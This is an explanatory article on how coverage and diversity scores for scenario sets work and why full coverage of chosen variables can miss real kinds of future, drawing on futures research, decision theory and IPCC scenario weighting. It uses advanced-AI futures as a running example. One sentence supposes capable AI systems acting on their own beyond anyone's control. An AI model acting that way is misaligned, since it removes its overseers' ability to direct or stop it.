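# Coverage of chosen variables versus coverage of real outcomes in scenario sets for AI

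## What does a coverage score for a scenario set measure?

A scenario describes one way the future might go. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, concluded that futures researchers disagree less about the word than they often claim. Part of the shared meaning is that scenarios come in sets, prepared as meaningful alternatives to one another. Governments, armed forces, oil companies and climate researchers use such sets to test a plan against several futures when nobody can assign those futures credible probabilities. People who study advanced AI now do the same.

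Four scenarios are a weak test of a plan if they are nearly identical. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2022) that most authors therefore want each scenario to be internally consistent and the set to span a range of futures instead of varying one theme. The set should also be small, because people find it hard to compare many qualitatively different stories. An analyst who can use only four or five scenarios wants to know how well they are spread, and several researchers have proposed scores to measure this.

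A coverage score measures how much of a space of possible futures a scenario set reaches. The analyst builds that space from a list of features on which futures may differ, but real futures can also differ in ways that are not on the list. A *kind of future* here means a group of possible outcomes that differs from others in a way that matters to a decision, whether or not the list records the difference. The score does not measure how many of the kinds of future that could really happen are in the set, though people who read "full coverage" in a planning document may well think it does.

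### From a story to a cell

A *variable* is a feature that the analyst lets vary between futures, and its *states* are the values it may take. (Seeve and Vilkkumaa call these uncertainty factors and levels, and others call them parameters and values.) For advanced AI, three variables could be the speed of progress (fast or slow), control over the most capable systems (concentrated in a few hands or dispersed among many), and the reliability of those systems (reliable, meaning they do what their operators intend, or unreliable).

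All the combinations of states make up the *variable space*, and each combination is a *cell*. Here there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of states, so it grows quickly as variables are added. In Seeve and Vilkkumaa's hypothetical case of a Finnish electricity sales company, three variables have four states and three have three, which gives 1,728 cells. Ten variables with four states each give more than a million.

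To place a story in a cell, someone has to apply an *encoding*, a rule that assigns the described future one state per variable. Suppose a workshop writes a story in which one company's systems take over most office work within three years and make few serious mistakes. The workshop encodes this as fast, concentrated and reliable. A second story, in which a single government hands its tax collection, welfare offices and police to equally dependable systems over the same three years, gets the same encoding. The differences between the two stories are lost before anyone computes a score.

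### Counting cells, pairs and states

The simplest *coverage score* is the share of cells that a set fills. With eight cells, a set of four scenarios in four different cells scores 50%, whichever cells they fill.

That is crude, since four scenarios that all assume fast progress get the same 50% as four that mix fast and slow. A finer count looks at pairs of states. The three variables form three pairs of variables, each pair allows four combinations, and so there are 12 pairs of states to fill. A single scenario fills three of them. Four scenarios can therefore fill all 12 only if they never repeat a pair, and this set manages it:

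- fast, concentrated, reliable
- fast, dispersed, unreliable
- slow, concentrated, unreliable
- slow, dispersed, reliable

For any two of the variables, all four combinations of their states appear exactly once. The set fills half the cells and every pair, so an analyst could correctly report its coverage as either 50% or 100%. The four all-fast scenarios fill only 8 of the 12 pairs, because they leave out every pair that involves slow progress.

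Seeve and Vilkkumaa use a laxer count, which requires only that every state appear somewhere in the set. They first ask experts to rate how well each pair of states fits together, and keep the combinations with the best average ratings. From these they pick the smallest number that together contain every state. If several selections are equally small, they choose the one whose least consistent scenarios are the most consistent. In the AI example, the fast, concentrated, reliable scenario and its exact opposite are enough. For three of the electricity company's variables (the field of competitors, customer turnover and digitalisation), the method yields four scenarios that contain all ten states, a perfect score. By the stricter counts, the same four scenarios cover 12 of 33 pairs and 4 of 36 cells.

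The laxer count is more practical. With ten four-state variables, a set of four scenarios fills at most four of about a million cells, a fraction too small to be useful for comparing sets. Covering every pair of states would take at least sixteen scenarios, because any two variables have sixteen combinations of states, and hardly any planners want that many scenarios.

### Scenario Diversity Analysis

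A *diversity score* measures how far apart the members of a set lie, rather than counting what the set reaches. The best-known one for scenario sets comes from Scenario Diversity Analysis, a method Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues presented in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (2016).

The analyst supplies the variables and their states, then removes combinations that could not occur together. The remaining combinations are the feasible scenarios. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* (Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, 2025) classifies the method as a type of consistency analysis, in which the analyst checks whether pairs of states can logically coexist. Removing impossible combinations improves plausibility and also reduces the number of scenario sets to compare. The electricity company's 1,728 cells allow about 370 billion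 different sets of four, too many to compare easily.

The next step is to calculate the distance between two scenarios. This distance, called a weighted Manhattan distance, is the sum of the differences between their states on each variable, each multiplied by a weight for how much that variable counts. If every variable has two states and equal weight, the distance is the number of variables on which the scenarios differ. For example, the distance between "fast, concentrated, reliable" and "fast, dispersed, unreliable" is 2.

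A set of four scenarios has six such distances, and the method condenses them into one number. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, who adopted the measure for their own work, write it as:

D = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × mean distance

The analyst chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1. The last step is to compare the candidate sets of the desired size and keep the one with the highest D. In the AI example, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight cells. For any w below 1, only the set listed above and the set of the four cells it leaves empty reach the maximum of 2.

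The score includes the smallest distance between scenarios because the mean distance alone can miss near-duplicates. Suppose two scenarios in a set are fast and concentrated, the other two are slow and dispersed, and the scenarios within each pair differ only in whether systems are reliable. The mean distance is 2, the same as for the best set, but the smallest distance is only 1, which lowers the score. The table gives the counts and distances for this set and some others, with w set to one half.

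| Set | States filled | Pairs filled | Cells filled | Smallest distance | Mean distance | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact opposites | 6 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four, all with fast progress | 5 of 6 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Four, as two pairs of near-twins | 6 of 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Four, best spread | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
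| All eight cells | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.36 |

A set with higher coverage can have lower diversity (D). The set that fills every cell has a lower D than the best set of four because its scenarios have close neighbours. The two opposites have the highest D in the table but fill only a quarter of the space. D can therefore rank sets of equal size, but it is a poor guide to how many scenarios to include. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) applied the analysis to six global sets in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* and found the same trade-off, in which more scenarios can cover more of the space but add redundancy.

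Distance scores can also favour sets that leave out middle states. Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn that a set which maximises distance may omit some states, including ones that workshop participants considered relevant and plausible. This happens if the pace of AI progress is given a third state, "moderate", halfway between slow and fast. Any set of four scenarios that includes a moderate one then has a mean distance below 2, so its D is also below 2. The old best set still scores 2, so the top-scoring sets contain no moderate scenario.

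Coverage scores also differ in what they measure the distance between. Carlsen and Eriksson's group compare the states that define the scenarios, while Eker and Kwakkel compare the outcomes. Eker and Kwakkel simulate a town that releases pollution into a lake and keep only the runs in which every outcome falls in the undesirable half of its range. They then look for the runs whose outcomes differ most, using straight-line distance instead of street-grid distance. Two runs with very different inputs can have similar outcomes, so they would count as diverse if compared by their states but as duplicates if compared by their outcomes.

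Eker and Kwakkel took the idea of combining the two criteria from Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), who chose scenarios both for diversity and for exposing the weak points of a proposed policy in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) instead built an optimisation meant to be robust when people are unsure how to frame the variables and states, or which combinations should count as diverse.

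### Two other uses of the word

"Coverage" has a second technical meaning in the neighbouring field of *scenario discovery*, and the two are easy to confuse because both belong to work on scenarios. In scenario discovery, an analyst runs a simulation many times with varying inputs and marks the interesting runs, such as those in which a policy failed. An algorithm then searches for a simple rule that picks out those runs. *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2021) explains that the usual algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and peels off thin slices, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of interesting runs in the box. The final box is a rule of the form "if this input lies between these values and that input between those", and practitioners call this rule a scenario.

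Coverage here is the share of interesting runs that a rule captures. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software library, gives an example with 882 runs, 89 of them interesting. The first rule, called a box, contains 45 runs, all of them interesting. Its coverage is 45 of 89, or 51%, and its density, the share of runs in the box that are interesting, is 100%. High coverage means that the rule accounts for most of the failures the simulation produced, but it does not measure how widely a set of stories is spread.

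Statisticians use "coverage" in a third sense, for samples. If a biologist nets nine species of butterfly in a valley, and those species make up 95% of all the butterflies there, the coverage of her sample is 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is the *missing mass*, the total probability of the categories missing from the sample. This sense is the closest to what a planner wants to know, because it refers to things in the world rather than to a grid someone drew. It also depends on probabilities, which a cell count leaves out. Four filled cells out of eight might hold 95% of the total probability or 5% of it, and the coverage score would be 50% in either case.

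From here on, "coverage score" without qualification means the share of a variable space that a scenario set reaches.

### What the scores catch

The scores are modest, but they reveal faults that a reader of the stories can easily miss. Carlsen and Eriksson's group had in mind conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and imbalance, where a set arbitrarily mixes cautious and extreme scenarios.

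Suppose an AI workshop produces four narratives, about medicine, schools, factories and the civil service, each with its own characters and plot. When they are coded on the chosen variables, three are slow, dispersed and reliable, and the fourth differs only in that progress is fast. The set covers 2 of 8 cells and 5 of 12 pairs. The smallest distance between scenarios is 0 and the mean is 0.5, so with w = 0.5, D is 0.25 out of a possible 2. On the features the participants had picked as important, they had one future and a small variation on it, though they thought they had four.

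Imbalance affects the scores differently. If the three slow, dispersed, reliable stories stay and the fourth becomes fast, concentrated and unreliable, the set contains three versions of the present and one catastrophe. The mean distance rises to 1.5, which looks adequate, but the smallest distance is still 0. This set tests a plan against one hard case and, three times, against the same easy case.

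Experienced planners, like workshop novices, can produce scenario sets that are less diverse than they could be. When Carlsen and colleagues applied their analysis to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, they found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. For anyone who accepts the variables, a low score is solid evidence of a problem, because the set neglects differences that its own developers said were important.

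### The claim to cover everything

Some researchers have drawn that inference in strong terms, most clearly Johansen (2018) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, he sets out to characterise the "entire solution space of future outcomes" for whatever subject field the analyst picks. His subject field is external threats to Norway's security. The analysis began as an assignment for the country's Chief of Defence, to supply scenarios for a 2007 defence study.

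General Morphological Analysis goes back to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who called it "totality research". The analyst splits a problem into variables, gives each an exhaustive list of states that do not overlap, and lays them out in a grid called the morphological box. Johansen's group chose four variables: the actor (four states), its goal (four), its method (eight) and its means (six). Together these give 768 combinations.

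The group then judged all 176 pairs of states for consistency and eliminated every combination that contained an inconsistent pair. These are the same kind of pairs as in the count above, but Johansen uses them to rule out combinations, not to score a set by how many pairs it covers. Twelve combinations remained, fewer than 2% of the total, and Johansen grouped them into six classes of scenario, ranging from strategic attack through terrorism and crime to peacetime military operations. According to him, the twelve contain all possible security challenges to Norway.

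This is a real improvement on four stories from a workshop. The grid lists every combination, so none can be forgotten, and anyone who disagrees with an exclusion can find the pair of states responsible. But the grid is exhaustive partly because the last state under "means" is "other means", a catch-all for anything the group failed to think of.

Some exclusions also rest on estimates about the world rather than on logic. The group ruled out a state seizing all of Norway's territory because the only candidate it could identify was Russia, which it judged incapable of this at the time and for the foreseeable future. The group dropped every scenario with regime change as its goal along with it.

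Johansen acknowledges most of these limits. He grants that no method will close the gap between scenario models and the real world, that changing the verdict on any one pair would change the result, and that there are no fixed answers to which variables are essential. He writes that there are obviously an infinite number of ways to break the problem down. The twelve surviving scenarios are exhaustive within the one his group chose.

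## Why can a set with full coverage leave out a whole kind of future?

The way a group breaks a problem down matters because every score described so far is calculated from coded scenarios, and no formula can recover information that the coding leaves out.

### The encoding argument

Write Ω for the set of all the ways the future could really go, in full detail, and C for the set of cells. The encoding is a function f that assigns each outcome in Ω to a cell in C. A set of n scenarios s₁, …, sₙ becomes a list of n cells, and a score is some function g of that list:

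score = g(f(s₁), f(s₂), …, f(sₙ))

The shares of cells, pairs and states all have this form. The diversity score D does too, though its g also includes the weights the analyst chose.

If f assigns two outcomes x and y to the same cell, replacing x with y in the set leaves the list of cells, and therefore the score, unchanged. This holds for every g. It also holds for Eker and Kwakkel's method, which compares simulated outcomes instead of inputs, because their f reduces a future to the few outcome measures that their lake model calculates.

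A set has full coverage if it has at least one scenario in every cell. This guarantees that it includes a given kind of future only if at least one cell contains nothing but futures of that kind. Otherwise, every cell holds some other outcome, and the set can fill every cell with those instead.

In the AI example, "fast progress under concentrated control" passes this test because it takes up two whole cells. "A government's AI systems run its tax offices and its police" fails because some of the eight cells contain futures like that, but none consists entirely of them. A workshop can therefore fill all eight cells and all 12 pairs without writing such a story.

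### Three ways to lose a future

Two different futures can share a cell because a listed state is too broad. A future in which a company's systems take over office work and one in which a government's systems run its tax offices and police both count as "concentrated", much as one set of generated conflict scenarios merges a settlement with a stalemate. Yet living in them would be very different for a citizen who wants to appeal against a decision. Splitting "concentrated" in two would separate them, so that control is held by a few companies, held by a few governments, or dispersed. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells, and the eight scenarios that used to fill every cell now fill 8 of 12.

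A future can also need a state that no variable lists. Suppose the most capable systems act on their own and no company, government or other group can direct or stop them. Control is then neither concentrated in a few hands nor dispersed among many, so f has no value for this outcome. A coder who has to pick a state will probably choose "concentrated", which puts this future in the same cell as futures where a few people are in charge. Adding a state such as "nobody in control" again gives 12 cells. A catch-all state like Johansen's "other means" defines f for every future, but it pools all the unlisted possibilities, so one story about any of them counts as covering them all.

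The remaining failure is an omitted variable. Any of the eight combinations of pace, control and reliability could occur whether the leading military powers are at peace or at war. But all eight scenarios may be set in peacetime without anyone having decided that they should be. Adding a fourth variable, for peace or war, fixes this and doubles the number of combinations to 16.

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Coders notice a missing state when a story doesn't fit any of the existing ones. Anyone who compares two stories from the same cell can see that a state is too broad. But if an omitted variable has the same value in every story, every story fits and every code is correct, so the omission can't be detected from the set alone.

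In 2014, Gary Dolphin, outlook manager of the British network company National Grid, said that its energy scenarios "collectively define an envelope within which the true future lies". Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) quote him in *The Scenario Culture*, a review of scenario practice. The scenarios then differed in economic growth and in the government's effort to cut carbon emissions. From 2018, National Grid built them on the speed of decarbonisation and on how far energy production moves from large plants to local ones. The 2014 scenarios set limits only on growth and the effort to cut emissions, so a future could fall within them with any degree of local production. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that if a set of scenarios is not exhaustive, none of them might occur.

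### What one more variable does to the score

Suppose a workshop has filled all 8 cells with eight scenarios, and someone then adds the peace-or-war variable. There are now 16 cells, but each scenario still occupies only one, so the set can fill at most 8 of them. Adding m two-state variables in total gives 8 × 2ᵐ cells, and the eight scenarios can fill at most 1 in 2ᵐ of them. That is at most 12.5% with three added variables and less than 0.1% with ten.

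Adding the new variable halves coverage whether or not the scenarios differ on it. Eight scenarios without a war fill 8 of the 16 cells, and so do four without a war and four with one.

Counting pairs is only somewhat more informative. Suppose the four scenarios that fill all 12 pairs of states all assume peace. Adding peace or war as a fourth variable makes six pairs of variables and 24 pairs of states. The set still fills the original 12. The other 12 combine a state of pace, control or reliability with peace or war, and the set fills the six that involve peace. It scores 18 of 24, or 75%, although none of its scenarios includes war.

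| Score of the four best-spread scenarios | Three variables | Peace or war added, all four peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| States filled | 6 of 6 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Pairs filled | 12 of 12 (100%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Cells filled | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| D, with w = 0.5 | 2 (best possible: 2) | 2 (best possible: 2.33) |

Longer lists of variables make the problem harder to see. Suppose a set fills every pair for k two-state variables, but another two-state variable has the same value in every scenario. When that variable is added to the list, the set still fills k/(k + 1) of the pairs, which is 90% if the original list had nine variables and 95% if it had nineteen. An analyst with a long list would therefore get a high score even after someone pointed out that peace holds in every scenario. Once the variable is on the list, the gap is easy to fix, since five scenarios can fill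 all 24 pairs in the AI example.

D does not fall, because a variable on which the scenarios agree adds nothing to the distances between them. Many measures of diversity have this property by design. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) includes it among the axioms for such measures and gives the example of a bookcase with no dictionaries, whose diversity stays the same when someone adds the category "dictionaries". That is reasonable for measuring how varied the books are, but a planner who wants to know what is missing needs a measure that responds to an empty category.

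A good score on the listed variables is also no evidence about the others. *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions* (2026) quotes an axiom from Pielou that when items are sorted in several independent ways, their total diversity is the sum of the separate diversities. On that view, an omitted variable that is independent of the listed ones adds its own diversity to the total, and that amount can't be calculated from the listed variables.

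### Distance from the centre

A variable left out of the list can still affect what happens. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, make this point about the computer models that governments use to plan power and fuel supply. They argue that what matters is how many independent uncertainties the system has, regardless of how many the model includes.

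They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Each of N independent variables is equally likely to be low (0), central (0.5) or high (1). The modeller's best guess is the central scenario, which sets every variable to 0.5 and so lies at the centre of an N-dimensional cube. The average distance from that centre to the possible outcomes is 0.333 with one variable, 0.536 with two, 0.682 with three and 4.08 with a hundred. With three variables there are 27 combinations, of which one is the centre and eight are corners, the points farthest from it. As variables are added, a smaller share of the possible outcomes lies near the centre, so the best guess resembles a smaller share of the futures it stands for.

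Part of this growth occurs because the cube gets larger as variables are added. The distance from its center to the farthest corner rises from 0.5 with one variable to 5 with a hundred. As a share of that distance, the average distance rises from 67% to 82% and then hardly changes. The share of combinations in which every variable is central falls much faster, to 1 in 3ᴺ for N variables, and this is the better reason to distrust a single central case.

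A scenario set can cover every combination of its listed variables and still rely on a single guess about each variable it omits. The eight AI scenarios may reach every combination of pace, control and reliability, but if they share one default on everything else, they cover only a small share of the possible futures. Suppose there are ten omitted two-state variables, independent and with even odds. The chance that the real future matches all ten defaults is 1 in 1,024, which is also the largest share of all the combinations that eight scenarios can cover. Even odds are too low, since people usually take likely things for granted. But if each default has a 90% chance of being right, all ten hold with a probability of about 35%, so the set is still more likely than not to leave out the actual combination.

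Elder and colleagues describe their experiment as highly simplified. Many uncertainties move together, so fewer are independent, and some of the rest may hardly affect a model's results. They still warn that a study with several hundred scenarios can have an "apparent exhaustiveness" that leaves readers thinking it has explored all the uncertainty. They add that the most influential uncertainties may be ones that nobody can express as a model parameter.

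### Who decides that two futures are alike?

A theorem by the physicist Satosi Watanabe shows that counting shared features cannot give a neutral measure of how different two futures are, so it cannot replace the analyst's list. Watanabe called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) gives the proof and discusses ways to avoid its conclusion.

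The proof can be shown with the AI example. A feature here is any selection from the eight cells. "Fast" selects four cells. "Either fast and reliable, or slow and dispersed" also selects four, so it counts as a feature too, though an odd one. Each cell is either in or out, so there are 2⁸ = 256 features. Any two cells share the features that include both. The other six cells can each be in or out, so there are 2⁶ = 64 shared features. By the same count, 64 features include the first cell but not the second, and 64 include the second but not the first. These numbers are the same for every pair of cells. If resemblance is the number of shared features divided by the number that at least one of the two cells has, it is always 64/192, or one third.

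"Fast, concentrated, reliable" is therefore as similar to "fast, concentrated, unreliable" as it is to "slow, dispersed, unreliable". Scenario Diversity Analysis gives distances of 1 and 3 for these two comparisons. The distances differ because the analyst chose to count only six features (fast, slow, concentrated, dispersed, reliable and unreliable) and ignore the other 250. That choice may be sensible, but nothing about the eight cells requires it.

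Blumson concludes that resemblance depends on shared properties weighted by how natural or important they are. Blumson also argues that several ways of counting only real or natural properties, to exclude contrived ones like the "either … or" above, fail. If a property counts whenever something actually has it, the resemblance between any two different cells is still one third. If only the most specific properties count, meaning the single cells, any two different cells share nothing and their resemblance is zero. The share of cells filled has the same defect, so four all-fast scenarios and four well-spread ones both score 50%.

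The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already considered weighting properties by importance and thought it gave little firm basis for judging similarity. *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", contains the same count of shared properties, followed by the example of luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander notices shape, size and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about where each bag is going and whose it is. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. Goodman adds that naming the respect in which things are similar makes the claim of similarity clear but also superfluous, because "similar in weight" just means that the bags weigh about the same. In the same way, "these scenarios are diverse" becomes clear when it is expanded to "they differ in pace, control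 and reliability", because a reader can then see that war isn't listed and ask about it.

In *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986), Watanabe grouped his duckling with another of Goodman's puzzles, the invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. He treated both as cases in which a conclusion depends on the language one starts from. Some researchers look for weights that do not come from anybody's interests. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) gives more weight to simpler features, meaning those that a shorter computer program can generate. Under these weights, two swans are no longer exactly as similar as a swan and a duckling. But how simply a difference can be described does not determine how much it matters to a plan.

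The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe made the weights an explicit part of their theory. Under the definition that Nehring and Puppe (2002) propose in *A Theory of Diversity*, the diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one member has. In the notation of *Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025), an attribute A is the group of things that share some feature, such as "being a mammal" or "living in the ocean", and carries a weight λ(A) that is never negative. The diversity v of a set S is then

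v(S) = the sum of λ(A) over every attribute A that some member of S has

All three coverage counts are special cases of v in which each listed attribute has weight 1 and every other attribute has weight zero. If the listed attributes are the six states, v is the number of states filled. If they are the 12 pairs, v is the number of pairs filled, and if they are the eight cells, v is the number of cells filled.

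The formula also gives the value of an additional scenario, which is the total weight of the attributes it introduces to the set. Once a set has full coverage, it already contains every weighted attribute, so another scenario adds nothing, whether it copies an old one or is the first to mention a war. If the workshop now gives "the leading powers are at war" a weight of 2 alongside its six states, the maximum rises from 6 to 8 and the peaceful set's coverage drops from 100% to 75%.

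The right source for the weights depends on the measure's purpose. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) applies the theory to competing technologies. Its weights reflect consumers' needs and tastes, and an attribute is relevant only if its weight is positive. For scenario sets, the natural source is the decision the set is meant to inform.

### When covering the variables is enough

Most differences between futures are irrelevant to any given choice, and a planner can fairly say that nobody needs all of Ω. If the payoff of the decision depends only on the encoded variables, then covering those variables is enough. This reply is correct, and its condition can be made exact. Write u(a, x) for the payoff of plan a if outcome x occurs. The condition is:

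whenever f(x) = f(y), u(a, x) = u(a, y) for every plan a under consideration

An analyst who tests a plan in all eight cells has then tested it against everything that could affect the plan's payoff. Each kind of future with different payoffs consists of one or more whole cells, so a set that covers every cell includes every such kind.

Weaker conditions are often enough. If a recession lowers every plan's payoff by the same amount, it doesn't change their ranking, so a list used only to choose between plans can omit it. Small differences within a cell also do limited harm. If each plan's payoff varies by at most ε within a cell, the plan that looks best in that cell's scenario is at most 2ε worse than the best plan in any real future there, since the scenario may overstate one plan's payoff by ε and understate the other's by ε.

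Large differences within a cell can change which decision is best. Suppose a benefits agency is deciding whether to hand its payments over to AI systems, and a workshop has filled the fast, concentrated, reliable cell with the story about a government. If the government runs the systems, the handover saves the agency 10 million a year. If a single company runs them, it raises its price once the agency's staff have left, and the handover loses 5 million. Keeping the staff gives 0 in both cases. An agency that relied on the workshop's scenario would choose the handover, even though keeping the staff may be better in half of the futures in that cell.

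The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In principle, his theory applies to a "grand world", whose states settle everything that could matter to a person. Nobody can list those states, so people reason in "small worlds", whose states are groups of grand-world states, just as cells are groups of outcomes. In Savage's example, a man chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. He is certain of what he will get in the small world, but each purchase is a gamble in the grand world, because the convertible is worth having only if he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying any car if illness in the family leaves him short of money.

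A small world can support the right choice even if the payoff condition fails, as long as each cell is assigned the correct average payoff for the futures in it. If government and company control are equally likely, the handover is worth 2.5 million on average and is still the better plan. If the chance of government control is below one third, keeping the staff is better. To get the average right, the agency needs to know how likely government control is, but its variables do not distinguish it from company control, and the probability cannot be found from a single story per cell. Savage accepted that a small world serves its purpose fully only if its probabilities agree with those of the grand world. He could give no criteria for choosing small worlds and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

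People sometimes know that the payoff condition holds, or nearly holds, because they set the payoffs themselves. For example, the payoff from a contract that pays a fixed sum if rainfall exceeds a stated level depends on little besides rainfall and whether the other party can pay. A modeller can also check the condition inside a simulation by varying the inputs that the scenarios hold fixed and seeing whether the ranking of plans changes, but this check cannot cover anything the model's equations cannot produce.

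No contract specifies the payoffs of a national AI policy, so to check the condition, an analyst has to imagine different futures within a cell and ask whether each plan would do equally well in all of them. This requires thinking of differences that the variables leave out. One counterexample, like the company that raises its price, proves that the condition fails. Finding many differences that don't affect how well the plans do is weaker evidence that it holds, because the analyst who thought of them also chose the variables and may overlook the same things again.

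Whether a scenario set covers enough can also depend on who uses it. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe a city that borrows National Grid's public scenarios to judge a district heating scheme, which would pipe heat from a shared source to many buildings. They note that reusing such scenarios saves money, but that general-purpose sets are less relevant to the user's specific question. A ministry setting national policy may need to consider little beyond decarbonisation and local production. The city's scheme also depends on the wholesale price of electricity, which can differ between two futures with the same levels of decarbonisation and local production.

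Whether the condition holds also depends on which plans are being considered, and that list can grow. A benefits agency that is only comparing two training courses for its staff may rank them the same way whoever runs the AI systems. Once somebody proposes a supply contract with an exit clause, it matters who runs them, because the clause is worth paying for only if a supplier might raise its price. Planners hold scenario exercises partly to come up with such proposals, and each new one may depend on something they could safely leave out when they chose the original variables.

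## Does the score change when the variables change?

Adding one two-state variable to the list halves the share of cells that a set can fill. But a planner can't work out from this arithmetic how much a result from a real collection would change with different variables. Much of the evidence on that comes from climate research, where the collections are large and people quote statistics about them.

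### Four lists for one database

For its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gathered emissions scenarios from modelling teams around the world. Each scenario traces quantities such as emissions, energy use and economic output to 2100. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity*, describe the collection as unstructured, made up of work that teams had done for different purposes. If a team submits twenty runs of its model with small changes between them, all twenty count towards statistics such as the median year in which emissions reach net zero. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute, warns that such statistics may bias targets towards the models with many scenarios in the database.

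The IPCC used to handle this case by case. In an earlier report on 1.5 °C of warming, it left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions hardly varied. It kept them for other parts of the report, where they were still informative on other variables.

Beath and colleagues replace these decisions with a formula. A scenario's weight is R × Q / D, where R (from 0 to 1) is its relevance to the question, Q (from 0 to 1) is its quality, and D is roughly the number of times the collection repeats it:

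D(i) = 1 + the sum, over every other scenario j and every variable n, of bₙ × exp(−Sₙ² / σₙ²)

Here Sₙ is the typical gap (the root-mean-square difference) between the paths of scenarios i and j on variable n. The radius σₙ sets how close two paths must be to count as similar, and bₙ is the share that the variable contributes, with the shares adding up to 1. If a collection holds only two identical scenarios, D is 2 and each gets a weight of one half. On any one variable, a gap as large as the radius reduces the similarity from 1 to 0.37, and a gap twice as large reduces it to 0.02. For carbon dioxide the radius is 2.75 billion tonnes a year. The group based its radii on how much the results of different models differ when they run the same scenario.

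D measures duplication, so it is not a coverage score, but it too depends only on the encoded scenarios. The supplement to the weighting study compares four choices of variables:

- **Expert weights, 15 variables.** Emissions, the economy, mitigation and energy count for a quarter each.
- **Correlation-adjusted weights, 8 variables.** The researchers grouped variables that tend to move together, kept one from each group, and gave all eight the same weight.
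- **Energy only, 7 variables.** Final energy, the energy delivered to users, counts for half, and six primary sources such as coal and gas share the rest.
- **Emissions only, 4 variables.** Carbon dioxide counts for half, and methane, nitrous oxide and sulphur share the rest.

The table uses four hypothetical pairs of scenarios to show how much the choice of variables can matter. It gives each scenario's diversity weight, 1/D, calculated with the formula. "Different" means so far apart that the similarity is practically zero.

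| The two scenarios | Expert, 15 | Adjusted, 8 | Energy only | Emissions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same emissions, different in everything else | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same energy use, different in everything else | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Different only in the seven variables that the adjusted list drops | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Same on all 15 variables, but only one includes a great-power war | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

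The first pair of scenarios match exactly on emissions but have nothing in common on energy. Each scenario in the last pair counts as half a scenario under every list of variables, and would under any other weighting of the 15 variables.

### How far the results moved

In the real database, the shifts were mostly small. In Beath and colleagues' main results, which use the eight-variable list, the median year for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088 among the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. Only 50 of the 97 reach net zero in the second half of the century, so the median scenario is close to the last one to reach it, and a small change in the weights can move the median date by many years. Among those 50 alone, the median moved by only three years, from 2071 to 2068. Among the 133 scenarios that overshoot 1.5 °C by more before coming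 back, it moved by less than a year.

The median amount of carbon capture and storage in 2070 also changed, rising by 13% in the low-overshoot group and by 7% in the high-overshoot group. The median year for reaching net-zero carbon dioxide emissions hardly changed in either group.

As intended, the weights reduced the influence of dominant models. The sum of the squared shares, a standard index of concentration, fell by 8–9% for models in both scenario groups. For research projects, it fell by 11% in the low-overshoot group and 6% in the high-overshoot group. The five lowest weights in the high-overshoot group all went to runs of the MESSAGE model whose carbon budgets differ in steps of 50 billion tonnes.

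The supplement combines each of the four lists with five settings of the radii, which makes 20 versions. Several changes went the same way throughout:

- The low-overshoot group reached net-zero greenhouse gases earlier.
- Both groups reached net-zero carbon dioxide earlier, though usually by very little.
- Both groups used more coal over the century.
- The high-overshoot group used less gas and more carbon capture.

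Other results depended on which variables were chosen. At every radius except the smallest, the high-overshoot group's net-zero dates moved further with the emissions-only list than with the lists that mix all types of variable. The share of the whole database from ENGAGE, a large modelling project, fell under the expert weights and rose slightly under the eight-variable list. Beath and colleagues also say that results for gas use can change with the inputs.

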